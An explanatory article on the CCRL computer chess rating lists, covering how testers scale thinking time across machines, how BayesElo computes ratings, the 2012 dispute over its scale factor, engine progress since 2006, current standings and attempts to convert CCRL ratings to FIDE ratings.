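# The CCRL computer chess rating lists as a record of engine progress

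## How CCRL tests engines and computes their ratings

The Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL) rank chess programs, known as engines, by playing strength. Members of a volunteer group of the same name run games between engines on their own computers, pool the results and compute an Elo rating for each engine. The difference between two engines' ratings predicts the expected score between them. By May 2026, the list for fast games alone was based on 1,961,809 games by 2,782 engines (CCRL, 2026).

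The lists interest people outside the hobby because CCRL testers adjust thinking time so that an engine gets roughly the same amount of computing on any machine. Engines play better with more computing per move, and computers are much faster than in 2005, so running each year's engines on that year's machines without this adjustment would mix progress in software with progress in processors. If the adjustment works, a newer engine's higher rating comes mostly from better software.

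### The group and its lists

The group formed around the end of 2005. The headers of its lists include "Tested by CCRL team, 2005-2026", as in *The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (14th March)* (2026), and the Chessprogramming wiki's *Engine Rating Lists* also gives 2005, but other accounts give 2006. The accounts may differ because two central members, Graham Banks in Auckland and Kirill Kryukov, then in Mishima, Japan, joined the group's discussion board late in the year, on 18 December 2005.

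Kryukov wrote the scripts that turn the games into lists, while Banks runs many of the tournaments and posts regular updates. Other testers have joined and left over the years. The Chessprogramming wiki's *CCRL* page at one time listed eight active testers. Hair (2013), in *Merger of the Also-Rans and CCRL 40/4*, reported that the fast list's header gave the number of testers as 18 when the list passed a million games in March 2013. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, thanked six.

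CCRL names most of its lists after their time controls. "40/40" meant that each engine had 40 minutes for every 40 moves. The FRC list covers Fischer Random Chess (Chess960), in which the back-rank pieces start in a shuffled order.

| List | Up to December 2019 | From January 2020 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long games | 40/40 | 40/15 | 40/15, or 15 minutes plus 10 seconds a move |
| Fast games | 40/4 | 40/2 | Blitz: 2 minutes plus 1 second a move |
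| FRC | 40/4 | 40/2 | 40/2 |

In January 2020 CCRL shortened its stated time controls from 40/40 to 40/15 and from 40/4 to 40/2, mostly because it changed its reference computer. Until then it had stated its times for an AMD Athlon from the mid-2000s. *CCRL 40/40, 40/4 and FRC lists updated (21st December 2019)* (2019) already described 40/40 as roughly 40 moves in 15 minutes on a modern computer, and 40/4 as roughly 40 moves in a minute and a half. Three weeks later, *CCRL 40/15, 40/2 and FRC lists updated (11th January 2020)* (2020) used the new names and gave a newer Intel processor as the standard. Engines got about the same amount of computing as before in the long games, and perhaps a third more in the fast ones.

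### One standard, many machines

CCRL's testers use different computers, and each tester scales the clock to a reference machine, an Intel i7-4770K. In December 2019 their machines ranged from an old quad-core Q8200 to the latest i7s and eight-core processors. People often mistakenly describe CCRL as running every engine on the i7-4770K.

Kryukov explained the original procedure in 2007, in the discussion attached to the testing conditions that CCRL publishes. A tester downloaded one particular build of Crafty, a free engine, ran its built-in benchmark with nothing else going on, and read off the elapsed time. The reference Athlon needed 48 seconds. The time for 40 moves, in minutes, was then

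T = 40 × (elapsed seconds) / 48.

A machine that took 55 seconds was slower than the reference, so it got more time: 40 × 55 / 48 = 45.8, or 40 moves in 46 minutes after rounding. The fastest machine in the group at that point, an overclocked Core 2 Duo, finished in 28 seconds, while a reader's Pentium 4 took 68 seconds. The formula gives these machines about 23 and 57 minutes for 40 moves, and a game on either would have counted as 40/40.

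The current benchmark works the same way but uses Stockfish 10, a version of the strongest free engine of its day. A CCRL member who posts as Modern Times gave the figures under the list update by Banks (2020), *CCRL 40/15, 40/2 and FRC lists updated (22nd August 2020)*. The benchmark searches 3,939,338 positions, which takes the i7-4770K 2,054 milliseconds. For the 40/15 list, the time for 40 moves in minutes is T = 15 × (elapsed milliseconds) / 2054, so a computer twice as fast as the i7-4770K would play them in seven and a half minutes. The number of positions never varies, so a tester who sees a different count has the wrong build.

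### The other conditions

Scaling the clock would achieve little if engines could get extra computing power or knowledge. Most of CCRL's remaining rules each block one source of these.

CCRL bans pondering, which means searching for a move during the opponent's turn. An engine that ponders gains extra time to search whenever it correctly predicts the opponent's reply. Testers also give each engine in an event the same amount of memory for its hash table, which stores positions the engine has already analysed. The standard is 128 or 256 megabytes, doubled for an engine on two processors and quadrupled for one on four.

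A good opening book, a file of prepared moves, can win games that the engine would not have won by itself, so testers switch off the engines' own books. An engine that cannot play without its own book cannot take part. All engines in an event use the same general book, which is not tuned to any particular engine and has lines of at most 12 moves by each side. Testers choose this book themselves, so the books vary. When one reader objected to the variety, Kryukov answered that a single book is easy for a lone tester but hard to impose on a large team.

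Learning must be off as well. Some engines avoid openings they have lost with and repeat ones they have won with. In the discussion under Rémi Coulom's *Derivation of bayeselo formula*, a programmer posting as diep pointed out that this can turn a small difference in strength into a lopsided match. Learning also violates an assumption behind the ratings. Coulom, who wrote BayesElo, the program CCRL uses to compute them, replied that it "assumes players of constant strength".

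A standard CCRL match is 30 games, or 60 for an interesting pairing, and anything up to 100 is acceptable. Engines sometimes do unusually well or badly against a particular opponent, so hundreds of games in that pairing would pull the rating away from the engine's general strength. Testers also avoid pairings with an estimated rating gap of more than 400 points, because the stronger engine would score over 90% and most of the games would carry little information.

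The rules leave some choices to the testers. They can run matches, round robins or knockouts. Some let the software declare a draw once both engines have evaluated the position as equal for a set number of moves. Kryukov has said he does not use this option, though he concedes that it saves a lot of time in long games.

### What the benchmark leaves unequal

The benchmark measures how fast one engine runs on one processor core. Kryukov explained that this lets single-processor engines search a comparable number of positions on different machines. An engine that can use several processors keeps the benefit of doing so, and "it becomes its own advantage which is reflected in the rating". So the default Blitz ranking of May 2026 had Stockfish on eight processors a few places above Reckless, another engine, on one. Anyone who wants to compare software has to use entries with the same processor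 count.

Two computers can tie on the Stockfish 10 benchmark and still run a neural-network engine at different speeds. Stockfish 10 dates from before Stockfish adopted neural networks, and it evaluates positions with hand-written rules. Most strong engines now use small neural networks, which run much faster with AVX2, a set of processor instructions that apply one operation to many numbers at once. Banks notes that all current testing uses AVX2 builds where they exist. The i7-4770K reference machine has AVX2 and the old Athlon did not, so part of what neural-network engines gained on the lists was available only on newer hardware, even though the clock scaling is meant to cancel out hardware differences.

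The scheme does not cover graphics cards, because testers cannot use the Stockfish benchmark to work out how much time a given card should get. In 2018 CCRL testers ran an early version of Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network engine designed for graphics cards, on ordinary processors, where it examined only a dozen or so positions a second. Later lists include Leela running on a graphics card, an RTX 2080 on the Blitz list and an RTX 5050 on the FRC list, and those ratings reflect the card as well as the engine.

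### From a score to a rating difference

The Elo formula connects ratings to results. If an engine stands d points above its opponent, its expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

For a lead of 200 rating points, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, so the expected score is E = 1/1.316 = 0.76. The stronger engine should therefore score about 23 points in a standard 30-game match. The expected score is 91% for a 400-point lead and 50% when the ratings are equal.

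With only two engines, one could use the formula in reverse to calculate the rating gap from their score. CCRL has thousands of engines, and most pairs have never played each other. Older software, such as Elostat, treated an engine's games as if they were all against one opponent of average rating. In *Bayesian Elo Rating*, Rémi Coulom shows that this can produce large errors. Suppose A beats B, B draws with C, and C beats D. The only evidence about B and C is that they drew, yet Elostat puts them 218 points apart because B's other opponent was strong and C's was weak. BayesElo puts them 16 points apart.

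### Fitting all the games at once

BayesElo begins with a model of a single game. The Elo formula gives only an expected score, and Coulom needed separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. He added two constants to the rating difference: A for the advantage of playing White, and D for how common draws are. Edmund, in *Advantage for White; Bayeselo (to Rémi Coulom)*, writes the model out:

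- P(White wins) = f(Black's rating − White's rating − A + D)
- P(Black wins) = f(White's rating − Black's rating + A + D)
- P(draw) = 1 − P(White wins) − P(Black wins)

where f(x) = 1/(1 + 10^(x/400)). The default values are A = 32.8 and D = 97.3, which Coulom estimated from 29,610 games of an engine tournament series called WBEC. For two equal engines they give White a 41% chance of winning and Black 32%, and leave 27% for the draw.

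Next the program looks for the ratings that make the recorded results most probable. Any set of trial ratings gives a probability for the result of each game in the database, and multiplying these together gives the probability of the whole record. BayesElo approaches the maximum in rounds, going through the engines one at a time and recomputing each rating from that engine's results and its opponents' current ratings. It stops when the ratings settle. Because every rating depends on all the others, the rating of an engine that has not played for ten years can still change by a few points when its old opponents play new games.

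A third component is the prior, a starting assumption that engines are close in strength. It keeps small samples from producing extreme ratings, and its effect shrinks as more games are played. BayesElo puts two engines 82 points apart after a 1–0 score and 338 points apart after 10–0, while Elostat puts them 600 points apart in both cases.

BayesElo also accounts for colour. After a single draw, it rates the engine that played Black 10 points higher, because Black is at a disadvantage. After many draws with the same colours, the gap would approach 33 points.

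The engine author H. G. Muller, replying to Edmund, noted that one draw counts as much as one win plus one loss in this model, so it pulls two ratings together with the weight of two games. In an example from the forum thread *BayesianElo or Ordo*, an engine that scores 76% with 48% draws comes out only about 160 points ahead, while the plain Elo formula gives 200. BayesElo has a scale factor that multiplies all rating differences by the same amount to bring them closer to ordinary Elo. The CCRL tester Adam Hair argued in *Ordo vs. Bayeselo* (2012) that the default value compresses the differences. CCRL recalculated all its lists with a changed BayesElo setting in January 2024, according to a notice that Banks quoted in the thread *CCRL rating list*.

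The model predicts White's advantage in CCRL's own games well but greatly underestimates draws. Under the default constants, White should score 54.4% of the points between equal engines, and White's actual score on the Blitz list of May 2026 was 54.6%. The model predicts a 27% draw rate for equal engines, but 45.9% of games on the whole list were drawn, even though that figure includes mismatches. Among the leading engines, the share was usually above 80%. Banks, in *Why is CCRL Outdated when it comes to Stockfish* (2024), attributed the high draw rate at the top to deep search, saying that with balanced openings the best engines can hardly outsmart each other.

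Because D is a constant, the predicted share of draws depends only on the gap in strength between two engines and not on how strong they are, as a poster named Michel objected in *CCRL question re bayeselo*. Edmund had earlier analysed 394,860 games from the 40/40 list and found that the best value of D rose from about 52 for the weakest pairings to about 180 for the strongest. For equal opponents, that means 15% draws at the bottom of the list and 47% at the top. Muller suspected that part of the trend came from the pairings, since the strongest engines mostly meet opponents close to their own level, and close matches produce more draws anyway. Coulom found the data interesting but had no time to change the program, and suggested that users set the constants themselves. He thought this should be good enough for testing engines without a huge difference in strength, but a list that runs from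 beginners' projects to Stockfish is harder to rate this way.

### Error bars, pools and the missing zero

Each rating comes with a margin, normally a 95% interval. On the Blitz list of May 2026, Stockfish 17.1 had a rating of 3792 ± 10 after 3,086 games, while Pupsi2 had a margin of ± 29 after 345. The margin shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of games. In the example with the 76% score, going from 1,000 games to 10,000 cut it from 18 points to 6. Torch was second on the Blitz list at 3785 ± 14. Its interval overlapped heavily with Stockfish's, and the list gave an 83% probability that Stockfish was stronger. The margins cover only luck in the games, so a mistimed clock, an opening book that happens to suit one style of play, or a wrong draw model would not widen them.

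The overall level of the list is a convention, so it has no margin of error. The formulas use only the differences between ratings, so raising or lowering every engine's rating by the same amount doesn't change any predictions. CCRL once lowered every engine's rating by 100 points, while a similar group, CEGT, lowered its ratings by 200. In the thread *CCRL live lists with 100 Elo reduction*, the poster Piotr Cichy complained that this had increased the offset between the two lists from about 50 points to 150, and proposed giving one well-known engine the same rating on every list.

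A rating therefore has meaning only inside its rating pool, the set of players linked by games, either directly or through other players. Under the 400-point rule, a 3700 engine will not play a 2500 engine, so the difference between their ratings comes from a chain of matches through engines in between. No such chain connects the separate CCRL lists, which draw on separate databases, so ratings on different lists can't be compared. Reckless 0.9.0 was rated 3766 on the Blitz list in May 2026. In September the same version was rated 4101 on the FRC list and 3822 on a newer list for Chess324, another variant with shuffled pieces.

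## What the lists have recorded since 2006

CCRL's longest record is its list for long games, which still shows ratings for engines from the group's first year alongside current ones. Banks's *Progress over the last 18 years* (December 2024) singled out Spike 1.1, which won the first CCRL Amateur Championship in 2006. Spike was rated 2690, and Stockfish 17 on one processor was rated about 950 points higher, an average gain of 53 points a year. The Elo formula predicts that Spike would score about one point in 240 games against Stockfish.

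Rybka, not Spike, was the best engine of 2006, so the gap from that year's leader must be smaller than the gap from Spike. The default lists show only the best version of each engine, which for Rybka is 4.1, released about five years later. On CCRL's Blitz list of May 2026, Rybka 4.1 has 3212 points on four processors, 580 fewer than Stockfish 17.1 on eight. Rybka's 2006 versions were weaker than 4.1, so the leader's gap in ordinary chess is probably between 580 and 950 points, or roughly 30 to 50 a year. This range is imprecise because its two ends come from lists with different time controls.

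### Why both ratings should come from one list

The difference between the top rating on an archived 2006 list and the top rating today includes every bookkeeping change made in between, as well as engine progress. CCRL's 100-point reduction of all ratings would by itself offset nearly two years of progress at Banks's rate.

Ratings also drift without any deliberate change. In the discussion under CCRL's August 2025 update, the engine author Yves De Billoëz complained that the same version of his engine lost about five points every few months. He compared the Blitz list with its January 2025 edition and found that engines below 1600 had mostly fallen, engines around 2700 had mostly risen, and higher-rated engines had fallen slightly. Modern Times, a CCRL member, warned against comparing against much older editions, because the Blitz list only started in 2020 and its early editions were still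 incomplete.

On a single current list, BayesElo fits the ratings of old and new engines together, with the same settings and the same zero point. Comparing Spike with Stockfish still depends on a long chain of matches linking the two.

The ratings of successive Stockfish versions form a more detailed series. *Stockfish 15 64-bit 1CPU and 4CPU Gauntlets for CCRL 40/15* (Banks, 2022) gives the ratings of all tested versions from one list, computed on 21 May 2022. The oldest, 1.01, was rated 2746, and version 15 was rated 3528. The table shows a selection of the 64-bit versions, with error margins of 9 to 19 points.

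| Stockfish version | Released | One processor | Four processors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 2009 | 2848 | 2946 | 98 |
| 4 | 2013 | 3119 | 3202 | 83 |
| 6 | 2015 | 3224 | 3289 | 65 |
| 8 | 2016 | 3299 | 3373 | 74 |
| 10 | 2018 | 3383 | 3457 | 74 |
| 12 | 2020 | 3472 | 3510 | 38 |
| 15 | 2022 | 3528 | 3540 | 12 |

On one processor, Stockfish gained about 68 points a year from version 1.4 to version 6, and about 42 a year from version 6 to version 15. A little of the early gain came from the move from 32-bit to 64-bit builds rather than from better chess programming. Where CCRL tested the same early version in both forms, the 64-bit build rated 15 to 37 points higher.

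### The dispute over the scale factor

Even on a single list, the size of a gap depends on the rating program's settings. In a reply to Banks's post about Spike, Modern Times noted that the rival group CEGT, using a program called Ordo, already put the improvement at over 1,100 points. In 2012, CCRL's testers and several programmers argued at length about the BayesElo setting that widens or narrows every gap on a list.

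Hair, in *SCCT Rating List*, gave the formula for BayesElo's default scale factor:

scale = 4 × 10^(D/400) / (1 + 10^(D/400))²

D is the program's constant for how common draws are. The formula divides the rate at which the expected score rises with a small rating lead in BayesElo's model by the same rate under the plain Elo formula. Draws lower the first rate, so the raw gaps are too wide to read as ordinary Elo, and the program multiplies them by the scale factor.

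With the default D of 97.3, the factor is 0.925, so a raw gap of 108 points appears on the list as 100. Setting the scale to 1 turns the correction off, so the same games now show a gap of 108. Hair got a D of 117.8 by fitting it to CCRL's complete fast list. With that value, the factor is 0.893, and a corrected gap of 100 would appear as 112 without the correction. In *SCCT Rating List*, the programmer Daniel Shawul mentioned 0.834 as another possible factor, which would turn 100 into 120.

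CCRL had adopted a scale of 1 on the recommendation of Hair, who had noticed that the default rating gaps were narrower than BayesElo's model implied and took this for a fault. CCRL had also begun to estimate D from its games instead of using the default. Together, the two changes made the gap between the same two engines differ widely between CCRL's complete list and its "pure" list, which leaves out duplicate versions of an engine. Under the defaults, Houdini, then the top engine, was rated above Numpty Omega, near the bottom, by 1,969 points on the pure list and 1,980 on the complete list. Under the new settings, the gap was 2,099 points on the pure list and 2,277 on the complete list.

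Houdini's rating was 3309 on one list and 3396 on the other. Modern Times asked which one Houdini's author should quote, and wanted to go back to the defaults. Shawul thought some disagreement between the lists was natural, since versions of the same engine often draw with each other and the complete list has many such games. But he too opposed a scale of 1.

Kai Laskos, another forum member, had the opposite worry. He took Elo ratings to mean that an engine rated 2900 should score 75% against one rated 2700, and he believed that BayesElo's default scaling broke this relationship. Shawul replied that setting the scale to 1 broke it. The formulas support Shawul. Ignoring White's advantage, the plain Elo formula gives an expected score of 76.0% for a 200-point gap, while BayesElo's model gives 76.2% with the default settings and 74.5% with the scale at 1.

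The argument ended on 30 September 2012, in the thread *Ordo vs. Bayeselo*, when the poster Michel suggested treating the raw numbers as being in a different unit, "bayeselos", which the scale factor converts to Elo. Hair accepted that he had been comparing the converted ratings with the wrong model. He had already said he regretted recommending a scale of 1, because with that scale two lists would be comparable only if their draw rates were nearly equal.

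The headers of old CCRL lists name BayesElo but not the settings used to calculate the ratings, which makes lists from different years harder to compare. Stockfish 15 had 3528 points in May 2022, and Stockfish 17 had about 3640 in December 2024. Between those dates, CCRL changed a setting and recalculated its lists, so some of the roughly 112-point difference may come from that change. Changing BayesElo's scale setting from the default to 1 would by itself widen a 950-point gap to 1026.

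### Current standings

The table gives the leaders on four CCRL lists, with the number of games in brackets. The Blitz leaders ran on eight processors. In DFRC (double Fischer Random), White and Black start with different arrangements of pieces. Chess324 keeps kings and rooks on their usual squares.

| List | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blitz, May 2026 | Stockfish 17.1: 3792 ± 10 (3,086) | Torch v4: 3785 ± 14 (1,210) | Obsidian 16.0: 3778 ± 13 (1,679) |
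| FRC, September 2026 | Reckless 0.9.0: 4101 ± 8 (6,418) | Stockfish 18: 4093 ± 9 (5,897) | Torch v4: 4081 ± 8 (8,300) |
| Chess324, September 2026 | Stockfish 18: 3829 ± 5 (6,750) | Reckless 0.9.0: 3822 ± 5 (6,733) | PlentyChess 8.0.0: 3809 ± 5 (4,922) |
| DFRC, November 2025 | Stockfish 17.1: 3797 ± 17 (890) | Torch v3: 3786 ± 17 (1,097) | Stormphrax 7.0.7: 3744 ± 16 (901) |

Stockfish 17 had a rating of about 3640 on the 40/15 list in December 2024. Banks scheduled the first one-processor games of Stockfish 19 for 5 September 2026 and the first four-processor games for 10 September.

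The order of the top engines is not settled. *The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (14th March)* shows that Stockfish 18 entered the FRC list in February 2026 at 4103 ± 12 after 2,649 games and led it. By September it had played twice as many games, its rating had fallen ten points, and a new version of Reckless had taken first place, though the two engines' rating intervals overlap.

Stockfish 18 is rated 264 points higher on the FRC list than on the Chess324 list, but each list is a separate pool with its own zero point, so the gap does not mean that it plays Fischer Random better. Banks reported in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (25th July)* that the tester known as Basti had restarted the Chess324 list from scratch. Stockfish 17.1 had 3845 points on the old Chess324 list, 16 more than Stockfish 18 has on the new one.

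The gaps between engines also differ from list to list, so subtracting a constant would not make the lists agree. Banks's *The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (27th December)* gives 558 programs on the FRC list and 26 on the DFRC list in December 2025. Engines had two minutes for 40 moves on the reference machine in FRC games, and 30 seconds plus 0.3 seconds a move in DFRC games. Stockfish 17.1 was 89 points ahead of Dragon 3.3 on the FRC list, 109 ahead on the old Chess324 list and 128 ahead on the DFRC list. On the Blitz list, which uses the normal starting position, it was 29 points ahead. Its lead over a weaker engine, Black Marlin 9.0, was 336 points on the FRC list and 163 on the Blitz list.

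### Draws and compression at the top

The Blitz gaps are narrower mainly because the best engines rarely lose from normal openings. Reckless 0.9.0, on one processor, drew 89.9% of its Blitz games. An engine that draws 90% of its games against an opponent and wins the rest scores 55%, which the Elo formula converts to a lead of 35 points. If it drew only 60% and won the rest, it would score 70% and lead by 147 points.

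This also helps explain why extra processors did so little for Stockfish 15. Going from one processor to four added 98 points to version 1.4's rating but only 12 to that of version 15, which could already draw most of its games on one. Draws are even more common in correspondence chess, where players may use engines and take days over a move. In *ELO rating*, a forum discussion on the chess site Lichess, one poster counted 126 draws and no decisive games in a world championship that began in 2022.

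Larry Kaufman, a developer of the engine Komodo, saw a ceiling in Stockfish's 2022 ratings. On four processors, Stockfish had gained only three points from version 13 to version 15. Kaufman wrote under Banks's list that at that rate it would need about forty years to get from 3540 to 3600, and that even this was probably too optimistic. The extrapolation was partly a joke, and it was statistically weak because both ratings had error margins of 17 points. On one processor, the gain between the same versions was 28 points. Uri Blass, replying to Kaufman, attributed the small gain to Stockfish's style of play and thought it could still gain 60 points by setting traps for weaker opponents.

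Small gains are hard to see on such a list. In September 2024 a user complained in *Why is CCRL Outdated when it comes to Stockfish* that the complete 40/15 list ranked Stockfish 17 below 16.1, and 16.1 below a development version from June 2023. Banks answered that the four-processor list needed hundreds more games. He also defended balanced openings and said the top ratings were bunched together as they are on human lists. He noted that the alternative list under discussion covered far fewer engines and used openings that heavily favour one side.

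The critics think such openings are now necessary. A poster in the Lichess discussion argued that balanced games no longer show Stockfish's progress, and called the top of the CCRL list "basically a coin toss". Stockfish's developers start their test games from positions in which White is about as likely to win as to draw. The engines play each opening twice, with colours reversed, so each gets the better side once. The pair is tied if both games are drawn or White wins both. An engine that wins with White and draws with Black wins the pair 1.5 to 0.5. According to the same poster, if White's advantage were even slightly smaller, both games would be drawn in almost every pair.

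"Coin toss" is a fair description of neighbours on the Blitz list but not of the whole top ten. Caissa, in tenth place, is 40 points behind Stockfish 17.1, well outside the error margins. The critics have a stronger case when it comes to successive versions of one engine. *VLTC Stockfish testing (vs. latest Stockfish release)* (Pohl, 2026) uses unbalanced openings and 3,000-game matches at 30 minutes plus 5 seconds a move. On its list of 11 November, Stockfish 17.1 is rated 3857 ± 8, Stockfish 18 is rated 3875 ± 8 and Stockfish 19 is rated 3905 ± 3, so the three intervals do not overlap. Only 63.4% of the 27,000 games were draws. White won 9,835 of the decisive games and Black won 40.

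The size of the gain still depends on the test. In *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*, Schröder measured a gain of 28 points from version 17.1 to 18, while Pohl measured 18. Schröder used faster games against nine other engines, and 62.1% of them were draws. For version 19, the Stockfish team announced a gain of up to 44 points, and Pohl measured 30. Pohl labels his numbers "Celo", for computer Elo, so that readers don't mistake them for human ratings. Dann Corbit, replying to Banks's post about Spike, raised a different objection to the method, writing that Pohl's site no longer measures regular chess strength.

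## Why a CCRL rating is not a FIDE rating

CCRL ratings and the International Chess Federation's (FIDE) ratings of human players are on different scales, even though both use the same Elo formula. Magnus Carlsen's FIDE rating peaked at 2882 in 2014, and Stockfish 17.1 is rated 3792 on CCRL's Blitz list. If the scales matched, Carlsen at his best would score about one point in 190 games against Stockfish. Attempts to convert one scale into the other have given very different results.

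### Why the scales differ

CCRL testers pair engines only with other engines, so no games connect their rating pool to FIDE's. Few games played elsewhere could link the two. In *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, Regan put the number of notable human-computer games under standard tournament conditions in the low hundreds over 40 years, with at most a dozen for any major version of a program.

Acher and Jézéquel (2026) faced a similar problem in *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?*, for which AI coding agents wrote 34 chess engines in 17 programming languages. They describe the engine lists, the FIDE pool and the agents' own test matches against Stockfish as three communities that "happen to use the same units", so an 1800 from one is not equivalent to an 1800 from another. To get comparable ratings, they had all the engines play the same panel of opponents.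 Comparing people with CCRL engines this way would mean persuading strong players to play many serious games that they would mostly lose.

Each scale also has its own zero point, and CCRL's is only a convention. The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF), which ran an older list, did try to keep its level in line with human ratings. It lowered its ratings by about 180 points in total between 1985 and 1989 and by another 100 in 2000, according to the SSDF record that John Kominek quotes in replying to De Billoëz (2026), in *Real engine ELO*.

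Human ratings also drift. A proposal published by FIDE argued that deflation had almost certainly reached the top 1,000 players, and meeting notes from the University at Buffalo mention a one-time correction to FIDE ratings on 1 March 2024. All the conversions discussed below predate that correction.

Openings also differ, because CCRL testers choose them for the engines, while human players prepare their own and a weaker player can steer towards lines that usually end in draws. In the 2016 forum thread *a direct comparison of FIDE and CCRL rating systems*, Komodo developer Larry Kaufman described test games in which Komodo gave a grandmaster rated over 2600 a huge time advantage. Komodo had no opening book in the first game, and the grandmaster got a large advantage as White and drew easily. They then played two games from the Exchange French, which has a drawish reputation, taking White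 once each, and Komodo won both.

Finally, rating gaps between engines overstate the gaps those engines would show against people. Kaufman thinks the main reason may be the randomised openings on engine lists. Kominek points out that the stronger player in a lopsided human pairing also scores less than the Elo formula predicts, and suspects that this is because people sometimes agree to a quick draw, while engines play on. In the thread *Rybka vs GM Joel Benjamin 2008 Draw Odds Match* (2022), Kaufman gives the example of a 2008 tournament game in which Benjamin, a grandmaster, agreed to a quick draw with him before he had the title himself. Kaufman believes the draw guaranteed Benjamin at least a tie for first.

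### Straight-line conversions

The best-known rule of thumb comes from the forum member Kai Laskos:

FIDE = 0.70 × CCRL + 840.

The rule leaves 2800 unchanged and shrinks every engine's distance from 2800 by 30%. An engine rated 2300 on CCRL therefore gets 2450, and one rated 3600 gets 3360. Laskos recommended the same calculation in 2019, after the engine author xr_a_y asked in *CCRL scaling versus human player* how to convert ratings from the 40/4 list. That answer was meant for tournament games, and for blitz Laskos would add 100 to 150 points, because engines are especially strong against people with little time to think.

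Kaufman had proposed a factor of 75% around 1990 and supported the 70% rule in 2016. By 2019 he thought 70% was right for the rival CEGT list and perhaps for CCRL's 40/4 list. He favored about 85% for the 40/40 list because, he thought, BayesElo already shrinks the rating gaps. If 2800 is again held fixed, a rating of 3600 becomes 2800 + 0.85 × 800 = 3480 with the 85% factor.

Kaufman's two percentages imply that a gap on CCRL's 40/40 list is about 82% as wide as the same gap on CEGT's. This matches his observation in *which is more realistic in human terms, ccrl or cegt?* (2020) that the lists roughly agreed around 3500, but that CCRL rated engines at the level of strong amateurs some 200 to 250 points higher. A conversion factor therefore applies only to one list, computed in one way.

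The fixed point is also uncertain. Kaufman did not anchor his 85% slope at 2800, and he argued that even an engine rated 2700 on CCRL would have a FIDE rating above 2800 if it had a good opening book. If a CCRL rating of 2700 corresponds to a FIDE rating of 2800, his slope converts a CCRL rating of 3600 to 3565. Laskos conceded that a straight line was probably too simple, and guessed that the factor for gains among the top engines might be only 0.40 to 0.50.

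### Comparing the quality of moves

The forum member nimh, who started the 2016 thread, tried a method that needs no games between people and engines. nimh used Komodo 8 to evaluate positions from human games and engine games, and measured how much each move reduced the player's expected score, instead of measuring the loss in pawns. A one-pawn advantage counts as an expected score of 84% and a three-pawn advantage as 99%, so a careless move in a position that is already won barely lowers the expected score. After adjusting for the difficulty of the positions, nimh fitted one curve relating average error to FIDE ratings and another relating it to CCRL ratings. A FIDE rating and a CCRL rating count as equal if they correspond to the same average error.

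The method has produced two conversion tables. The earlier one converts CCRL 1500 to FIDE 2080, and the 2016 one converts it to 624. The table below compares them with the straight-line rules, both with 2800 as the fixed point.

| CCRL rating | 70% rule | 85% rule | Move quality, earlier | Move quality, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3600 | 3360 | 3480 | – | 3130 |
| 3200 | 3080 | 3140 | 2910 | 3069 |
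| 2800 | 2800 | 2800 | 2870 | 2963 |
| 2300 | 2450 | 2375 | 2780 | 2680 |
| 1500 | 1890 | 1695 | 2080 | 624 |

Laskos tested the 2016 fit and called it overfitted. With so few data points, a flexible curve can follow their noise and give badly wrong values outside their range. A straight line narrowly failed the statistical test and nimh's curve narrowly passed, but Laskos considered both results borderline and wanted perhaps twice as many points. nimh replied that some extrapolation was unavoidable because there were too few games between equal players below 1700 or above 2800.

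The ends of the 2016 table are hard to believe. At the top, going from 3500 to 3600 on CCRL adds only 12 FIDE points, which Kaufman called "clearly absurd". nimh thought the computer used for the analysis might be too weak for Komodo to judge players stronger than itself.

At the low end of the ratings, the engine author Chris Tatham compared himself directly with his own engine. It was rated 1441 on the 40/4 list, and he scored 28% against it in many games. His last official human rating, not from FIDE, was 1456, and he thought he had become weaker since. By the Elo formula, the engine was at most about 1620 on the scale of his human rating. The 2016 table would put it below 624 and the 70% rule at about 1850, so neither fits his results.

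nimh's figures also assume that people do not use anti-computer strategy, such as closing the position and building up an attack too slowly for the engine to see it coming. On that assumption, nimh estimated that Stockfish 7 on the best available hardware would perform at 3100 to 3150 against people. Laskos worked out that Carlsen, at 2850, would then score 1.5 points in ten games against a 3150 engine, which was more than Laskos expected.

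### Games against grandmasters

In the most famous late match, held in Bonn in 2006, Deep Fritz 10 beat the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, 4–2 (FIDE, *World Chess Champion Vladimir Kramnik vs. Deep Fritz*, 2006). Kramnik was rated 2750, so the score corresponds to a performance rating of about 2870 for Fritz. CCRL rates Deep Fritz 10 at 2830 on four processors. The two figures are close, but if Kramnik had won one of the games he lost, the match would have ended 3–3 and Fritz's performance rating would have been 2750. Regan rated Fritz's moves instead of its results and got 2985, plus or minus 160 points.

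The rules also favoured Kramnik. Doggers reported in *Kramnik-Deep Fritz starts today* that Kramnik could see Fritz's opening book on a screen, with statistics for each move, while Fritz was playing from it. He could also adjourn long games, and Fritz could look up endgames only if they had five pieces or fewer. Kaufman added that Kramnik had months to practise against a copy of the engine, and said the match was in effect a handicapped one.

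Fritz's other results also suggest that the scales cross somewhere near 2800. Vincent Lejeune, replying to Kaufman, listed five events between 2002 and 2006 in which versions of Fritz played Kramnik, Garry Kasparov and other leading grandmasters. Fritz scored 15.5 points from 26 games, and CCRL rates the versions from 2004 to 2006 between 2700 and 2830. The versions ran on different computers, so the total can't be used to rate any one engine. An older program, Rebel Century, drew a four-game match in 2001 with Loek van Wely, who was rated 2714. CCRL rates it 2543, which converts to 2620 under the 70% rule.

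Kaufman considers Rybka's games against grandmasters the most solid evidence for a strong engine. In January 2008 Rybka played Joel Benjamin eight times, with 90 minutes a side plus 30 seconds a move. Benjamin had White in every game, and draws counted as wins for him. He drew two games and lost six, so Rybka won 7–1 by normal scoring.

Kaufman started from Benjamin's rating of about 2600, then added 338 points for the score and 35 because Rybka always had Black, for a total of 2973. One more draw for Benjamin would have lowered this by more than 80 points. Rybka ran on eight processor threads, in a version slightly newer than the commercial 2.3.2a. Kaufman estimated that 2.3.2a on one thread of a modern i7 would have performed at about 2900, or 2825 once he allowed for the fall in FIDE ratings since the match. CCRL rated that version 2961. A year earlier, in the thread *REAL ENGINES ELO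 COMPARED TO HUMANS?* (2021), he had judged CCRL's figure only about 50 points too high for classical chess.

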